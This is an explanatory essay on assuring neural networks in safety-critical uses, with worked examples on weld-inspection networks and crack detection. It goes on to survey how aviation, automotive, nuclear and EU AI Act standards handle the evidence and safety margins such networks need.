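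### What a larger detectable crack does to the interval

Suppose, with illustrative figures, that a crack in a weld becomes dangerous at a depth of 15 mm and that the network reliably finds cracks of 3 mm. If the exponent *m* in the crack-growth law is 3 and the geometry does not change, the time a crack takes to grow from depth *a* to the critical depth *a*c is proportional to

1/√*a* − 1/√*a*c

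For growth from 3 mm to 15 mm, this is 0.577 − 0.258 = 0.319. Suppose this growth takes 12 years. The owner inspects every 6 years, half that time, which usually gives two chances to find a crack.

The owner then uses the same network on an unfamiliar weld, where it reliably finds only cracks of 6 mm or larger, twice the previous size. The expression falls to 0.408 − 0.258 = 0.150, so the growth time is 12 × 0.150/0.319, or about 5.6 years. The interval should fall to about 2.8 years, which means the owner has to inspect more than twice as often.

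The danger is that the owner won't know about the change and will keep inspecting every 6 years. A crack just under 3 mm at one inspection would be about 5.7 mm at the next, still slightly too small to find reliably. By the inspection after that, it would have reached 15 mm.

Most cracks would have luckier timing. If they pass 6 mm at random times between inspections, about 94% would get one inspection while they were large enough to find, and 6% would get none. With a 10% chance of a miss at each inspection, about 15% of cracks would reach the critical depth unfound. With two independent chances, the figure would have been 1%. (This ignores lucky finds of smaller cracks.)

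### When the same network looks twice

The 1% figure holds only if the two misses are independent, which is doubtful for a network. EPRI Journal points out that a frozen network always gives the same output for the same data. The data will differ somewhat at the next inspection, because the crack will have grown and the probe will follow a slightly different path. But whatever caused the first miss, such as the crack's angle, may well still be present.

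Suppose the network misses 10% of cracks at any one inspection. It would miss some of these every time, and it misses the rest by chance. The table shows how many cracks would remain undetected.

| Cracks it would always miss | After one inspection | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

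All four networks would get the same average score in a trial that scanned each crack once. The third network's owner would expect to miss 1% of cracks after two inspections but would miss more than 5%. More inspections would hardly help, because the network would still miss 5% of cracks. Other plants using the same version would tend to miss the same kinds of crack.

Testers could find out which row applies by removing the probe, setting it up again and rescanning the flaws the network missed. If the network missed all three flaws from the Pacific Northwest test on every rescan, the misses would clearly not be independent. Until someone does a test like this on suitable welds, the owner should treat repeated readings by one network as a single chance to find a crack.

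### People and networks together

Human inspectors are an imperfect standard of comparison because they miss flaws. According to EPRI Journal (2026), inspections once missed so many that American regulators nearly forced plants to shut down until they repaired or replaced components. The industry responded with a training programme and later with formal tests for inspectors. EPRI (2025) lists fatigue, distraction and the lack of an independent review among the causes of missed flaws. A person needs about 90 minutes of concentration to read the scans of one reactor-lid tube carefully, but about 2 minutes with a network's help.

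Human errors are partly independent, because a tired analyst may miss a crack that a colleague would find the next morning, but they can still have a common cause. The poor scan at Duane Arnold in 2005 would have been hard for anyone to read, and a network reading it might also have missed the crack.

How much a network helps depends on which data the person still reads. Suppose a person and a network each miss 10% of cracks, independently of each other. If both read all the data and someone investigates whatever either of them flags, they will miss only 1%. If the person reads only what the network flags, the person cannot catch cracks that the network missed. If the person also wrongly dismisses 5% of the flagged cracks, the pair will miss 14.5%, which is worse than either of them alone. If the network missed only 1%, the pair would miss about 6%, which is better than the person alone.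 Reading only the flagged data is therefore reasonable if the network is much better than the person at detecting cracks in the weld being inspected.

False calls can weaken the arrangement further, as false alarms do with any monitor. More than half of the network's calls in the Pacific Northwest test were wrong.

ENIQ concludes that a network needs qualification however people use it, even when a person reads all the data and the network checks it separately. The ordinary inspection still takes place in that arrangement, but knowing that a network will check their work may influence the analysts.

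Owners could measure how well an analyst and a network work as a pair by adding digital copies of known flaws to scans of their own welds. Developers already use such virtual flaws in training. The owner could give the altered scans to the analysts and the network without the flaw locations, then count how many flaws each missed and how many both missed. The copies would have to look realistic and should not come from the set that the developers used to train the network.

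## What standards and regulators require

The Swedish Qualification Centre could approve the Ringhals network because the nuclear industry already had a procedure for qualifying inspections. Developers of most other learned components must use newer documents, several of which are still drafts. The requirements for what a developer must show are largely the same across these documents, but there is much less guidance on how good the results have to be.

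### The documents so far

The broadest document is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC, the main international bodies for technical standards. The report, usually called TR 5469, describes risks and methods but sets no requirements for products to meet. Its successor, TS 22440, is a specification in several parts. Comments on a committee draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed on April 11, 2026.

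ISO published PAS 8800 in December 2024 to supplement its existing safety standards for road vehicles. Aviation has taken longer. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write standards for the aviation industry, set up a joint committee in 2019 to produce a single document numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft, reports that a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments and gives June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's public schedule, now lists ED-324 as a draft due on December 31, 2026, with supporting information to follow in June 2027.

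The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is also writing rules. It published a first proposal in November 2025 and took comments until March, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. As of September, it had not responded to them. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

### The operating domain and the data

A developer first has to state the conditions in which the component will operate. EASA's approach requires this for both the learned component and the system around it. PAS 8800 likewise starts with the roads and weather in which a vehicle will drive, then uses them to define the inputs its network can receive. TR 5469 is less specific because it covers every industry.

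For a car that has to recognise stop signs, the vehicle's operating domain might be British roads with at least 250 metres of visibility. The operating domain of its network would also need limits on the size of a sign in pixels, the camera's angle and the brightness of the picture. Low sun could put a picture outside those limits even when the car is on an approved road in clear weather, and so within its own domain.

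The developer then has to show that the data cover that domain. In ordinary aircraft software, engineers can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. Nobody can do that for a network's weights, so SAE International and EUROCAE want to use "learning assurance" instead, meaning evidence about the data and the training process. PAS 8800 treats a dataset almost as an engineered part, with its own requirements, checks, maintenance and analysis of how its faults could cause harm. This is close to the data stage of AMLAS. None of these documents specifies how many pictures would be enough for every network, and it is hard to see how they could, since the number depends on the failure rate the developer wants to claim.

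### Performance, and a limit on the consequences

The presentation on ED-324 describes safety in machine learning in terms of performance at agreed thresholds and which errors are acceptable. Developers derive the thresholds from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft system, so they differ by function. PAS 8800 takes the same approach for cars and also expects an assurance argument, which is essentially a safety case. TR 5469 sorts AI technology into three classes: one that existing safety standards can handle, one that needs extra methods, and one for which nobody yet has adequate methods.

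The most definite restriction in the ED-324 draft is that developers can't use the first issue for any function above level C, where failures are serious but well short of catastrophic. Aviation engineers give each function a level from A, where a development error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft also covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service.

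The committee says it set the cap because the technology is new, but the cap also fits the failure rates that testing can demonstrate. Existing guidance for large aircraft allows a system failure of level C severity about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the zero-failure rule, demonstrating that rate takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would accumulate in one year. Demonstrating the target for catastrophic failures would take three billion hours without a failure.

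### An independent safety function

TR 5469 covers the use of AI inside a safety function, as a tool for designing one, and in equipment that a conventional safety function protects. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, which gives the scope of part 2 of TS 22440, keeps all three. In the third case, for example, a boiler might have a learned controller and an ordinary pressure switch that cuts off the fuel. Most of the safety argument can then rest on the switch, which engineers know how to assess.

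Aviation engineers have a similar option. Existing guidelines allow a level C part to contribute to a function whose failure would be catastrophic, if an independent level A part would also have to fail before the catastrophe could happen. In principle, a learned component could therefore help an aircraft to land, if a conventional system could prevent a disaster without it. EASA's guidance also has a section on reducing the risk that remains when developers can't fully explain a network. PAS 8800 includes monitors and redundant designs among its measures. In each case the developer still needs evidence that the two parts rarely fail together, and tests of runtime monitors have shown that they can easily do so.

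### Changes after approval

ED-324 excludes learning in service, so its committee can treat a deployed network as ordinary software, which is either qualified or not. A retrained network is then a new version that needs new evidence. PAS 8800 extends assurance into service, with monitoring of vehicles on the road. EASA (2026) describes its own approach as covering the whole life cycle.

European machinery law allows safety components to learn, but it requires outside checks. From January 20, 2027, an outside body must assess any safety component whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). The machine must also stay within defined limits whatever it learns. This is much easier to ensure if something other than the network enforces the limits, such as a speed governor on a robot arm.

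### Pressure equipment and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its main technical requirements on systems it classifies as high-risk. These include networks used as safety components in products that an outside body must assess under the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act. One of those laws is the Pressure Equipment Directive, which covers the design and manufacture of boilers, vessels and piping, and requires outside assessment of all but the less hazardous equipment.

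In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and moved only machinery out of Section A of the annex, where the Act's high-risk rules apply directly. Pressure equipment stayed in Section A. Cars and aircraft were already in Section B, where lawmakers rely on legislation for each industry to bring in the requirements, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains.

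The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component that is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A network that shuts down a boiler when it predicts dangerous pressure clearly qualifies. One that only adjusts the burner to save fuel qualifies only if its failure would be dangerous. If a bad adjustment could overheat the boiler but a relief valve would almost certainly prevent a burst, the manufacturer and the regulator might well disagree about whether the network's failure endangers anyone.

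This route probably doesn't apply to networks that read scans of welds during service, because they are tools for inspecting vessels, not components of them. The directive also excludes equipment designed specifically for nuclear use if its failure could release radioactivity, which would exclude the reactor lids at Ringhals. For those inspections, qualification under a scheme such as ENIQ's remains the main safeguard.

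The high-risk rules for products in Annex I apply from August 2, 2028, a year later than lawmakers first planned. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Manufacturers will have to decide whether retraining counts as a significant change, and they will have an incentive to decide that it doesn't.

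Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply, providers must show that their data are relevant and sufficiently representative, declare their systems' accuracy, and provide for logs and human oversight. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness but does not define that level. It also exempts some changes from a new assessment if the provider specified them in advance, much as the FDA does through its change control plans.

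Harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to comply with its laws, are meant to supply the detail. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on how providers should manage quality. The rest, including those on how to demonstrate accuracy and robustness, were still in development.

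### The British nuclear regulator

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals rather than prescribing methods. The law requires an operator to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and the operator explains in a safety case how it has done so. Inspectors compare the case with "relevant good practice", which can include codes, guidance and international standards. A 2026 ONR policy states that the law does not prescribe this good practice (reported in Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). An operator could therefore use TR 5469 or ENIQ's method to support a network's safety case, or try to justify another approach.

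Inspectors use ONR's Safety Assessment Principles when judging safety cases. ONR consulted on a revision from July 27 to September 18, 2026, and planned to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future* (2026).

ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a consultants' report, examined how well the principles suit machine learning. It found the principles strong, but concluded that inspectors would need to interpret the supporting guidance and develop new reasoning to apply it to networks. It recommended new guidance on data and on what it means to "understand" a network.

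That guidance includes a two-legged approach to computer-based safety systems. The first leg, production excellence, is evidence that the developers built the system well. The second, independent confidence-building measures, includes tests by people outside the development team. The second leg is fairly easy to apply to a network, because outsiders can collect new pictures and count the errors. The first is harder to apply, because careful training gives much less assurance about a network's behaviour than careful programming gives about a short program's.

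### Why none of them has a factor of 3.5

None of these standards or laws sets a general numerical margin for a learned component. The numbers that regulators and code writers use apply to other things.

| Source | Number or limit | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| ASME code, Division 1 | 3.5 | Tensile strength divided by allowable stress |
| Civil aviation targets | 1 in a billion flight hours | Catastrophic failures of an aircraft system |
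| ONR's principles, 2014 edition | 1 in 100,000 demands | Best claim normally allowed where one cause could defeat several backups |
| ED-324, seventh draft | Level C | Severity of the failures a network may contribute to |
| EU AI Act | None; accuracy must be "appropriate" | High-risk systems |

ONR's figure most resembles a margin. It limits how reliable an operator may claim a system to be, even when a calculation gives a better result, because the calculation may have omitted something. A regulator could set a similar limit for networks without knowing when they fail. But the limit would only restrict what people claim, and would not make a network safer if its actual failure rate were a hundred times higher than the limit allows.

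Developers of networks mostly lack the common unit and failure record that a factor like 3.5 is based on. The AI Act also covers products as different as toys, lifts and medical devices, so a single factor would be meaningless across all of them. A standard for one industry could be more specific, for example by setting a minimum for ENIQ's "performance margin" for a particular type of weld. For now, ED-324's cap seems the best substitute. Like the extra thickness that early code writers required in boilers, it allows for ignorance, in this case by keeping networks out of functions whose failure would have the worst consequences.

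The same gap exists for general-purpose AI, such as the models behind chatbots. The EU's voluntary code of practice (2025) commits developers to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's most serious risks are acceptable. The margin must allow for abilities the model may gain after the assessment, tests that fail to reveal what it can do, and safeguards that people get around. The code gives no figure or unit for the margin, so its size is a matter of judgement. The European Parliament points out that following the code also doesn't give developers the presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes introducing safety cases and reviewing a model before it moves from research to staff use and then to release. These reviews will be more convincing if people outside the company can challenge the safety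 cases.

### Fixed rules or goals?

Supporters of fixed rules can point out that regulators can write many useful rules without data on past failures. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* describes a hypothetical forklift truck whose automatic brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The truck keeps no record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the network was at fault. A regulator could require such a record without knowing how often networks miss pedestrians. The article criticises the EU for removing machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements when the European Commission has until August 2028 to write equivalent ones. Manufacturers can follow standards in the meantime, but standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

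Rules are also easier to enforce, because an inspector can check whether a log exists without the expertise needed to judge a safety case. Leveson doubts whether regulators have that expertise, and her doubts apply to any regulator that sets only goals.

*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly provided more time. Detailed rules for a new technology can also be too strict or too lenient. If a regulator required every weld-reading network to find 99% of cracks, it might exclude a network that finds 95%, even if human inspectors find only 85%. If it required 80%, owners might treat that figure as proof of safety. If the regulator sets a goal instead, the operator has to explain why a particular detection rate is enough for a particular weld.

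British experience suggests that goals don't prevent bureaucracy. A government taskforce reported in November 2025 that nuclear regulation had become more process-heavy than the risks justified and that safety cases had grown in volume and complexity, according to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026). The UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* describes a system that favoured process over safe outcomes. Haddon-Cave had found similar problems in military safety cases. Ministers accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations, but an outside assessment in September 2026 found significant progress on only 10, according to Wangmo.

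For learned components, it seems best for rules to specify the evidence required and leave the required performance to be argued for each use, because regulators don't know enough to set one error rate for every use. They do know enough to require a stated operating domain, a random test sample that played no part in training, a measured miss rate for any monitor, and a new assessment after retraining.

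The EU AI Act will require providers to report serious incidents. These reports could start a record of neural network failures, like the one ASME has for pressure vessels, and eventually allow better estimates of failure rates. But regulators would also have to collect data on how often people use each system and in what conditions, because the number of incidents alone doesn't give a failure rate.
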